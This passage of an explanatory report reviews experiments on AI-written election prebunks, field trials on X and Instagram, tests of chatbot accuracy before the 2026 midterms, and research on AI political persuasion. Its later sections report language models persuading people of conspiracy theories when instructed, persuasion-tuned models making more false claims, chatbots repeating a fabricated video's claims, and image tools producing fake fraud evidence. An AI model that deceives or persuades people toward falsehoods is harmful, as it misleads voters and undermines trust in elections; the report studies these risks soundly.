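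People in the prebunk and placebo groups learned the same election result, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the swing makes a small effect harder to detect, because people's confidence changed for reasons unrelated to the prebunks. The standard error nearly doubled, from 0.039 to 0.070. Republicans who had just gained confidence because Trump won may also have needed less reassurance about audits and voter lists.

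The confidence interval at the follow-up runs from −0.06 to +0.21, which includes both zero and the original effect of 0.163, so we can't tell whether the effect disappeared or persisted undetected. In the August experiment, the effect on confidence was gone within weeks with no election in between, which suggests that it would have faded here even without the election.

In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), factual information raised Republicans' belief in election integrity by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the effects were still present two weeks later, after the 2024 result. By comparison, the prebunks' immediate effect on national confidence was only about 0.05 standard deviations, assuming people's answers varied as much as they did in August.

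As Linegar and colleagues note, rumor belief was more stable than confidence, but the election result affected it too. Republicans' belief went from 0.31 points above that of similar Democrats to 0.17 below, a swing about half as large as the one in confidence.

### The people who didn't finish

The researchers randomized 8,093 people, but only 5,431 completed the first survey. Of the others, 2,352 stopped partway, and YouGov removed 310 for rushing or giving poor-quality answers. The main sample of 5,432 includes one more person, whose final answers are missing.

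Losing a third of the participants doesn't necessarily distort the comparison if similar people leave both groups. If the prebunks drove away committed believers, though, those who stayed would believe the rumors less on average, even if the prebunks had changed nobody's mind. In the placebo group 67.9% finished, and in the prebunk group 66.3% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

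The researchers calculated Lee bounds to check how much this difference could change the results. These bounds are the smallest and largest effects that remain after removing the surplus finishers from one group, assuming first that they all had the highest scores and then that they all had the lowest. The effect on rumor belief stayed between −0.14 and −0.48. The effect on national confidence stayed between +0.03 and +0.23, so in the worst case it is close to zero. The method assumes that the prebunks made some people quit but never kept anyone in the study who would have quit with the placebo. The bounds don't account for sampling error.

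The result on confidence was even weaker in another analysis, which included only the 37% of participants who passed both attention checks. The effect on national confidence fell to 0.046 and was no longer significant, while the effect on rumor belief was almost unchanged at −0.316. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and the smaller sample makes it less precise, but it is another reason to trust the finding about rumors more than the one about confidence.

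Another problem is that the placebo might have affected trust in elections. It covered making a plan to vote and the laws that stop people with felony convictions from voting. If the part about those laws made people see elections as unfair, the prebunks would look better by comparison.

To check, the researchers compared placebo participants who got the felony material first with those who got it second, and found no significant difference in election confidence. However, everyone in the placebo group received both subjects before answering the final questions, so the comparison can show whether the order mattered but not whether the placebo changed everyone's confidence by a similar amount. An unrelated subject, such as the cooking sauces in the Carey experiment, would have avoided this doubt.

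### Why freer conversations change beliefs more

The best-known experiments on AI and false beliefs used much less scripted conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, which makes it more plausible that prebunks affect rumors they don't cover.

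Costello and colleagues issued a correction in September 2026 that revised the participant screening. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the reduction is still about 20%.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two new experiments with 2,193 people to investigate why the conversations work. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points.

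No other change made a detectable difference. The conversations still worked when the AI gave much shorter replies, when it was told to inform people instead of persuading them, and when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds. However, the experiment could reliably detect a change's impact only if it removed more than about half the effect, so friendliness or length may still matter somewhat.

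People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations also worked well on people with little trust in it. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others in which belief fell about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests people were responding to the arguments and not just deferring to a machine.

The second new experiment is the most relevant to the choice between a chatbot and an article. Conversations with GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14.6 points, while a single message reduced it by 11.8. Belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about unrelated subjects. After adjustment, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

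Conversation had a clearer advantage in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on British political issues. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the AI could present many more arguments than would fit in 200 words.

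These results suggest why the election chatbot did no better than the articles. In a conversation, an AI can present more facts and choose the ones that address a person's own reasons. Linegar and colleagues deliberately limited the chatbot's ability to do either by giving it a script and the same material as the articles.

The conversations about conspiracy theories also had much larger effects. They reduced belief by 13 points out of 100 more than in the control group, which equals 1.3 points on the election study's scale, four times the effect of the prebunks. Part of the reason is that Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, whereas many voters in the election study already rejected the rumors, so their belief couldn't fall much. This can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans started at about 7 out of 10 and still moved by only 0.31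 points.

Political beliefs, such as those about election fraud, can also change. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues used tailored AI conversations with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that the conversations reduced these false beliefs. Participants in the conspiracy studies also didn't have to read misleading articles before giving their final ratings, as voters in the prebunking experiment did.

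In *Just the Facts*, GPT-5.2 wrote the single message for one person after reading that person's reasons, unlike an ordinary article. An election office that posts the same article for everyone doesn't know why each reader believes a rumor. It could ask readers for their reasons and have a model reply once to each, which might keep most of the benefit of a conversation. But every reply would be new, so officials could no longer check the text before voters read it.

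## Would it work on voters outside a survey?

In their two experiments, Linegar and colleagues gave the prebunks several advantages that an election office could not count on:

- YouGov put the prebunk on the screen of everyone assigned to it. At home, voters can scroll past.
- Participants read the misleading articles straight afterwards, while they still remembered the refutation. Real voters may come across the rumor weeks later, or may have heard it already.
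- The prebunk covered the same rumor as the misleading article. In August, the language model even had that article as input.
- Participants belonged to a panel whose members earn rewards for completing surveys, so they had a reason to keep reading.

The survey setting may also have affected how sincerely people answered.

### Were participants just being helpful?

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Prebunk readers had just read an article calling the rumor false, so they could easily guess, and some may have lowered their ratings without changing their minds. Placebo readers had seen only the Breitbart article, and some may have assumed that the researchers expected it to persuade them. Both reactions would make the prebunks look more effective than they were.

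Researchers can test for demand effects, where participants try to please them, by telling some participants the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this while repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. Participants who knew the hypothesis didn't confirm it more strongly than those who weren't told. Some results shifted when the researchers also offered money for the expected answers, but there was still no detectable average change.

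A less comforting explanation for this is that many participants didn't take in what the researchers told them, as Gaurav Sood suggests in the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). People who skim a hint can't act on it, and they may also skim a prebunk.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how large demand effects could be by deliberately hinting to participants what the researchers wanted. Across 11 standard tasks, their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider modest. A bias that large would account for most of the prebunks' immediate effect, which was about 0.15 standard deviations of rumor belief. However, a bias of that size is close to a worst case, because nobody told the voters what answer the researchers wanted.

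A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. The World Bank's blog lists the usual precautions, such as having a different organization ask the questions some time later, or measuring what people do instead of what they say. Another is the list experiment, in which participants report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Researchers add the sensitive statement to only half the lists and compare the average counts.

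Linegar and colleagues surveyed participants again after a delay and still found an effect on rumor belief. But the same company asked the same questions, and participants rated their own beliefs each time. Demand effects may have inflated the results somewhat, though they probably don't explain all of them.

### How much could a real campaign change?

Even if the measured effect is entirely real, a campaign would achieve much less per voter, because many people would never see the prebunk and many who did would never meet the rumor. A simple calculation shows how quickly the average shrinks:

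average effect = share of voters who read the prebunk × share of those readers who later meet the rumor × effect on someone who does both

The immediate effect in the August experiment was 0.55 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The shares in this table are assumptions for illustration, except in the top row, which describes the experiment.

| Voters who read the prebunk | Readers who later meet the rumor | Average reduction in rumor belief across all voters |
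|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.55 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0.14 points |
| 10% | 30% | 0.017 points |
| 2% | 10% | 0.001 points |

Suppose the third row describes a state with 5 million voters. Then 500,000 people read the prebunk, and 150,000 of them later meet the rumor. In August, the share of people rating the rumor above 5 ended up about 6 percentage points lower, relative to where it started, with the prebunk than with the placebo. At that rate, about 9,000 fewer people would believe the rumor immediately after meeting it. That could be worthwhile for a cheap article, but it is less than 0.2% of the state's voters, and many of those 9,000 would probably have stopped believing the rumor within weeks anyway.

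The calculation optimistically assumes that a prebunk works just as well after a delay and against a version of the rumor that the model wasn't given. It also leaves out any benefit to readers who never encounter the rumor, which the experiments did not measure. People who follow their county election office online may also be the least likely to encounter or believe fraud rumors.

Researchers would need about half a million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.017 points with a survey like the one in August. A campaign could therefore help thousands of people without a survey detecting any effect.

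### Trials on X and Instagram

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem on Twitter, now X. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, they bought advertisements in 2021 and 2022 aimed at 967,640 accounts that followed people whose posts had been flagged as misinformation. They meant to show half the accounts a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and the other half a video about how children learn.

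For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' lists and filled the remaining places with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users saw a video, so the videos reached at most 7.5% of the intended audience. The researchers couldn't tell which accounts those were.

They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. They attribute this to the missing audience rather than the video, which had worked in earlier experiments. That is plausible, but it means the trial can't show whether the video works on social media. A follow-up survey didn't help because it produced only 68 valid responses.

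Roozenbeek and colleagues also explain why sharing is especially hard to change. A prebunk can stop someone from sharing a falsehood only if that person would otherwise have shared it by mistake. They cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation do it for partisan reasons. A prebunk might still protect the beliefs of the many people who see rumors but never share them.

The results on Instagram look much better. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 in February 2025. The video warned about emotional manipulation and gave a weakened example of it, the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, the researchers showed users another headline and asked which of two manipulation techniques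 it used.

| | Saw the video | Did not see it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first quiz | 59.6% | 38.2% | 21 points |
| Correct answers, five months later | 66.4% | 44.0% | 22 points |

The first quiz had 806 responses, 403 from each group. In the video group, the researchers sent it only to the 45,285 people who had watched at least half the video, or 12% of those the advertisement reached, and fewer than 1% of them answered. The result for the video comes from about one in 930 people who saw the advertisement, and those people were probably unusually interested in it.

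This selection matters more because the comparison group did not go through it. Users in that group did not have to watch half of anything first, and they were less than half as likely to answer the quiz. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers reserved users born in April, July and October for comparison. Birth month is a sensible substitute for random assignment, but it can't correct for the later selection of attentive viewers.

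The quiz had one question with two possible answers. People who hadn't seen the video did worse than chance, so many of them must have thought the wrong label fit better. Viewers may have learned which label the researchers meant without getting much better at spotting manipulation.

The five-month result is also less impressive than it sounds. The researchers think mostly different people answered the second time, so the study did not track what individuals remembered. Prebunking effects usually fade, but a gap caused by differences between the groups could stay the same. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated viewers may have answered the later quiz. They also describe an earlier YouTube campaign that did assign viewers at random, where the improvement was about 5% to 10%.

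If the video produced a 21-point gain in everyone who watched at least half of it and no gain in anyone else, the average gain among everyone it reached would be 2.6 points. The study also did not measure whether anyone became less likely to believe any false claim.

The trial does show that short videos are cheap to distribute. A thousand views cost $8.25, or about 16 cents for each person who watched at least half. Getting people to read an article would be harder. Users who had watched the video clicked a link to learn more on 0.31% of views. At the same rate and price, $825 would buy 100,000 views and send about 310 people to an article, at roughly $2.70 each, and some of them would leave before reaching the refutation.

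### Do reminders make the effect last?

Linegar and colleagues suggest that lasting confidence in elections might require regular prebunks, which they call "boosting". The best evidence on this comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 people, none of them about elections.

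Their experiment with text is the most relevant because some participants did not see the misinformation until days or weeks after the prebunk, a delay that the election experiments did not include. Participants estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and the misinformation was a petition suggesting that scientists disagree.

Without a prebunk, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. When people read the prebunk just before the petition, their average estimate rose from 85% to 92%. The table shows how the prebunk's advantage changed when people saw the petition later.

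| When people saw the petition | Effect of the prebunk (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 |
| After about 8 days | 0.38 |
| After about 29 days | 0.28 |
| After about 29 days, with a repeat of the prebunk in between | 0.48 |

About half the effect was left after eight days. If election prebunks fade at a similar rate, the average effect would be about half as large for voters who saw the rumor a week after the prebunk. Reading the prebunk a second time seems to have restored some of the protection, but the difference between one prebunk and two was not statistically significant. People who read it twice did remember it better.

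In an experiment with videos, reminding people how emotional manipulation works produced the largest effect after 29 days (*d* = 0.44, compared with 0.23 without a reminder). Repeating the original video or warning people about the threat again made little difference (about 0.25 each). Maertens and colleagues conclude that these effects last mainly because people remember the content.

This suggests that an election office should repeat the explanation of placeholder birth dates and leave out the warning about people who spread lies. But the office would have to reach the same voters again. If 10% of voters saw each message and the two audiences were unrelated, only 1% would see both.

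### Who would deliver the articles?

State and local election offices are the obvious choice to deliver the prebunking, since they run American elections and know the local rules. Linegar and colleagues cite research showing that voters have more confidence in local vote counts than in the national one, so voters may trust a county office more than a federal agency.

But many election rumors accuse the officials who would refute them. Someone who thinks the county clerk helped steal an election has little reason to believe the clerk's article. Officials from the voter's own party might be more persuasive, as Republicans who rejected Trump's claims were in the experiments by Carey and colleagues. Linegar and colleagues did not compare messengers, so their results can't show whether someone who believes a rumor would respond differently to the same article from a clerk, a social media company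 or a local civic group.

Federal agencies are now much less likely to deliver prebunking messages. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that election officials no longer get the training and free services CISA used to provide, and that the federal government has stopped supporting the network through which they shared information about threats. Norden said many officials would refuse federal help even if Congress funded it again, because they no longer trust the government.

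The Trump administration also removed CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, according to Scientific American. The archived copy is still useful, but CISA won't update it when election procedures change. In the Carey study, Fogarty and coauthors suggest the National Association of State Election Directors and the National Conference of State Legislatures as other sources of similar explanations. An office could also supply its own rules and records.

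These sources can supply the facts, but they can't replace the federal government's support. Norden pointed out that the president and the administration themselves repeat many falsehoods about elections. A Republican voter could therefore read a careful article from a state office and hear the opposite from a president they trust. Stephan Lewandowsky told Scientific American that the federal government no longer acts in good faith to keep elections fair, and he doubted that prebunking could do much to stabilize democracy in those circumstances.

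Social media companies can reach far more people than a county office, and Linegar and colleagues suggest that these companies could develop prebunks with academics and government agencies. But in January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US fact-checking program and rely on notes written by users. Others can still buy advertisements, but they depend on the company's rules and staff. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues lost touch with their contacts there for months. The money left in their advertising account disappeared the following February, which ended their plans for another study.

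Civic groups can also pay for advertisements. Reality Team, a US non-profit, helped run the Instagram campaign after getting Meta's approval to advertise on social issues. Groups that rely on newsletters or other subscriptions would have more trouble finding an audience. *What we know about reducing misinformation* warns of a "reach deficit" because people must sign up, and those who distrust elections may be especially unlikely to do so.

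### Before the 2026 midterms

In Caltech's August 2026 announcement, Alvarez said AI-assisted tools would be particularly helpful in the midterms. Linegar said that, besides the public demonstration of the article-writing tool, the team was working with state officials to develop chatbots that would answer voters' questions using each state's laws and procedures.

Caltech did not name the states, say when the chatbots would be available or report that any election office had published the AI-written articles. The evidence that the articles and chatbot change beliefs comes from the two surveys in 2024, and no results show how either affected voters in 2026.

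The chatbots for states also have a somewhat different purpose. A voter who asks how to return a mail-in ballot needs a correct answer, whether or not it changes their beliefs about fraud. An office could judge such a chatbot by its accuracy and how many voters use it, but good results wouldn't show that it works as a prebunk.

To test prebunks in a real campaign, an election office could email an article to a random half of its voters. A separate organization could later survey people from both halves without mentioning the email, which would make demand effects less likely. To measure the effect of the campaign as a whole, the researchers would have to include people who were sent the article but never opened it. The sample would have to be very large.

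### Should officials try to change voters' minds?

Even if the articles work, a critic could object that an election office should not use psychological techniques to persuade voters about a politically contested subject. Officials want the public to trust their work, and in many states a partisan politician runs the elections. The articles also warn readers about "politically motivated actors", which could sound like an attack on the official's opponents.

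Linegar and colleagues reply that prebunking "is not censorship of political expression" but information that helps people evaluate misleading claims. They are right that it isn't censorship, since nobody removes the rumor or stops people from repeating it. But their reply doesn't fully answer the worry about persuasion. Without silencing anyone, a government that spreads falsehoods about elections could use the same method to make voters distrust accurate reports.

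A better defense is that election offices have a duty to explain how they count votes, and that readers can check many of the facts, such as whether a state uses placeholder birth dates. Whether someone used drop boxes to steal an election is also a factual question, but whether a state should allow them is a political choice. The rumor that some voting methods are inherently insecure mixes the two kinds of question, so an article refuting it could easily become an argument for keeping those methods.

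An office could reduce this risk by sticking to the factual claim, linking to its records, admitting real mistakes and asking officials from both parties to approve the text. It could also leave out the warning about other people's motives, which is the most political part of the article. The experiments by Carey and colleagues suggest that the facts would still be effective without it.

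## Can AI systems be trusted on elections, and can they persuade people of falsehoods?

In tests during 2026, AI chatbots almost always rejected well-known conspiracy theories about elections. They were less reliable on local voting rules, and most could not recognize AI-generated images. Language models can also persuade people of false claims when instructed to. An election office that uses AI to answer rumors therefore has to watch for the model's mistakes, and it competes with people who use the same technology to spread rumors.

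### Well-known conspiracy theories

The Brennan Center tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They asked about rigged machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims. Norden told Hendrix that every chatbot disputed every theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. This surprised him because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with their users.

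However, one answer in three contained a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. In an example from *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude was asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker. It correctly explained why this is implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Like the wrong percentage in the voter fraud prebunk, this error didn't affect the conclusion.

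The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation, got similar results in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes ISD's tests of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The researchers wrote 50 leading questions based on false or misleading claims, five for each of ten states. In English, the models refuted the claim in 91% of their answers and endorsed it in 4 of 300.

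Most of the remaining answers were vague. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The models did better on specific fraud allegations from past elections, probably because journalists and fact-checkers had written so much about them.

That is a weakness when a falsehood is new. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who checked the rumor with one of those tools could have ended up more convinced of it.

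### Local voting rules

ISD also asked 15 practical questions about voting in each of the ten states, after consulting current and former election officials. Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong.

GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini at 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. ISD asked each model every question only once, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini could be due to chance, but the gap between these two and the rest is too large to be. All six did worse in Spanish, where 55% of answers were accurate and complete, mostly because the models left out more details.

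Some of the mistakes could prevent people's votes from being counted. If an Arizona election office can't match the signature on a mail-in ballot, the voter has a few days after the election to confirm it. Five of the six models gave an old deadline of five business days. In 2026 the limit was five calendar days, so a voter who relied on the models' answer could have shown up on Tuesday 10 November, two days after the deadline.

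States United, a non-profit that works on elections, got much better results. For *AI and Elections* (2026), its researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries how to register to vote and when elections would take place. In the fall of 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained an error. When the researchers asked a broader set of questions in January and February 2026, they found no errors in 402 responses.

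The improvement is probably real, but the zero is less impressive than it sounds. The second round covered three states instead of six, and partway through, Google began answering many election questions with a list of links and a nine-word introduction, which made no claims about voting that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 responses took this form. The researchers also counted incomplete answers separately from wrong ones, and ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

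Chatbots still made mistakes closer to the midterms. In October, researchers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven of them about voting logistics. Of the answers, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a report by NPR. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time and ChatGPT about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

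Schaul and Duncan (2026) set a harder task in the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases, the chatbots did not say which congressional district the address was in.

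About 41% of the guides named the right district, about 11% named the wrong one, and the rest left it out. When the chatbots did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, calls the omissions "a nearly 48-percent error rate", although those guides gave no district rather than a wrong one.

### Why the error rates differ so much

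The table shows how much the tests differed. It includes a test by the company Forum AI that Bloomberg Government covered in May in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Registration, dates, voting methods and candidates in three states | No errors, but many incomplete answers |
| ISD, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | 12% outdated or wrong |
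| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% outdated or wrong |
| Brennan Center, February–August 2026 | Conspiracy theories | About 33% with a factual error |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections, as part of a wider test on news | Nearly 36% with a factual error |

Some of the variation comes from how the testers counted errors. A long rebuttal of a conspiracy theory makes many more claims than an answer giving an election date, and one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If an answer makes 20 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the answer has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error. A model could therefore get nearly every individual fact right and still have the error rate the Brennan Center found.

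ISD deliberately picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or a history of disputes, so the error rate it found is probably higher than a national average would be. In Pennsylvania, every model gave an outdated answer, in English or Spanish, about mail-in ballots with a missing or incorrect date. A court had ruled in 2025 that officials can't reject a ballot for that reason alone.

The wording of a question can also determine whether an AI system's answer includes important information. Utah asks voters to put four identifying digits on their mail-in ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter who had never heard of the four digits might, only 4 of 36 did.

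Models also do badly when they don't look anything up. In ISD's test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete. But citing more sources doesn't guarantee accuracy. The two best of the six models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors in the voter guides to websites whose incorrect information seemed to have been produced with AI.

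Chatbots have improved a great deal since the last presidential election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an early 2024 test in which most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 claimed that Californians could vote by text message. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He added that few voters would otherwise spend hours researching their choices at the county clerk's office.

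These results suggest that when AI writes prebunking messages, it is best at explaining why a familiar conspiracy theory is wrong and worst at adding local details. An official reviewing a draft should therefore focus mainly on deadlines, legal requirements and other facts that vary by state.

### Fake images

A chatbot can reject a familiar claim about voting machines because its training data and search results contain many refutations, but those don't help it judge whether a photograph is real. The Brennan Center used AI tools to make fake evidence of election fraud, including a picture of someone stuffing mail-in ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves.

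Since August 2026, California has required AI companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. But most chatbots don't check for the labels, according to a follow-up test in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). The law also doesn't require companies to use labels that other companies' tools can read.

In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the Brennan Center's tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT had started answering prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. But Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

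Better safeguards against fake evidence of fraud may not prevent other political fakes. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced images with false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

Linegar and colleagues tested their articles only against written misinformation. An article about how officials protect drop boxes might also make people doubt a fake picture of ballot stuffing, but a picture may seem more like direct evidence than text does.

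### Persuading voters in any direction

Two papers from December 2025 show how well AI can persuade people about politics. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About two months before the 2024 US election, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The model that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points.

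These effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, though not all of it was accurate. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right.

The other paper is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the British research that found conversations more persuasive than short messages. It appeared in *Science* and covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made less difference.

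The researchers also checked more than 466,000 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A likely reason is that the most persuasive models packed their answers with information, and a model that has to produce more claims may run out of true ones. This doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, since the number of claims may have mattered most.

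But it is a warning for anyone trying to improve prebunks. An election office might test hundreds of versions on voters and keep the most persuasive, instead of relying on experts' approval. If it didn't check the facts, it could end up favoring versions that contain errors.

People can change their minds about a candidate or policy without coming to believe anything false, so Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested false beliefs more directly in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They had 2,724 Americans each talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and told the model to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. The standard version had similar effects.

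Participants also rated the AI more favorably when it promoted the conspiracy theory. But a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. The model also became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A propagandist would leave out that instruction, but an AI company could build it into its products.

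These results are consistent with the Brennan Center's finding that chatbots reject conspiracy theories. The Center's researchers questioned the chatbots as ordinary users would, whereas Costello and colleagues instructed the model to argue for a theory. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may refuse such instructions more often. But a model that gives voters accurate answers by default may still argue for a falsehood if the person who sets it up tells it to.

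Political campaigns already use chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these chatbots may give false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. As with prebunks, the experiments probably overstate what a real campaign could achieve, since the campaign has to get voters to start a conversation and continue it.

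### Can corrections keep up?

Savat says AI could counter election misinformation "at the same speed that false narratives spread", and Caltech describes the team's tool as prebunking rumors "in real time". These claims hold for the writing, since a model can draft an article in minutes. But AI speeds up the writing of false stories just as much, and the people writing them don't have to check any facts.

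Suppose a rumor reaches half of its remaining audience every 12 hours. The table shows how many of the people who will eventually see the rumor could still get a prebunk first, depending on how long the prebunk takes to write. It assumes everyone receives the prebunk as soon as it is ready.

| Time to check the facts | Time to write the article | Audience that has not yet seen the rumor |
|---|---|---|
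| 10 hours | 2 hours (a person) | 50% |
| 10 hours | A few minutes (AI) | 56% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours (a person) | 84% |
| 1 hour | A few minutes (AI) | 94% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that AI drafting makes little difference if the facts take most of a day to establish. Preparing the facts in advance helps far more. An election office that already has a checked explanation of its voter rolls can respond almost immediately to a new story about 150-year-old voters. It can't respond as quickly to a claim that a particular polling place threw away ballots that morning, because somebody first has to find out what happened.

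Most election rumors are variations on old ones. Norden said he would bet that conspiracy theories about the 2026 results would repeat the themes of every election since 2018. This repetition suits Linegar and colleagues' method, because officials could prepare the facts, and even the articles, before the campaign begins.

Cheap AI writing matters less when the same themes recur, because a small staff could prepare articles on a few dozen of them without AI. By 26 October 2026, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). A few people could have written 32 articles during the campaign. AI would be more useful for adapting each article to the rules of 50 states and thousands of local election offices, but it also makes the most mistakes on those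 rules.

Neither election offices nor people who spread falsehoods can count on an audience just because they can produce text easily. But people who spread falsehoods can pretend to be someone else. Ahmed describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation. An election office has to publish under its own name, and some of the people it most needs to reach already distrust it.

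Chatbots could give officials another way to reach voters. In ISD's test, 60% of the sources models cited for practical voting questions were government websites. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that election offices remove outdated pages and make current ones easy for AI systems to read. Chatbot answers and the office's own prebunks could then draw on the same accurate page.

Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that political campaigns are also structuring their material so that AI models will use it in their answers (*AI is getting better at election facts*).

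It is unclear how many voters officials could reach through chatbots. Wilkins cites a Pew survey from late October in which only 8% said they had used a chatbot to look up information about the election. Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI for election information. The surveys may have covered different periods or kinds of AI. Many people read an AI summary above their search results without opening a chatbot.
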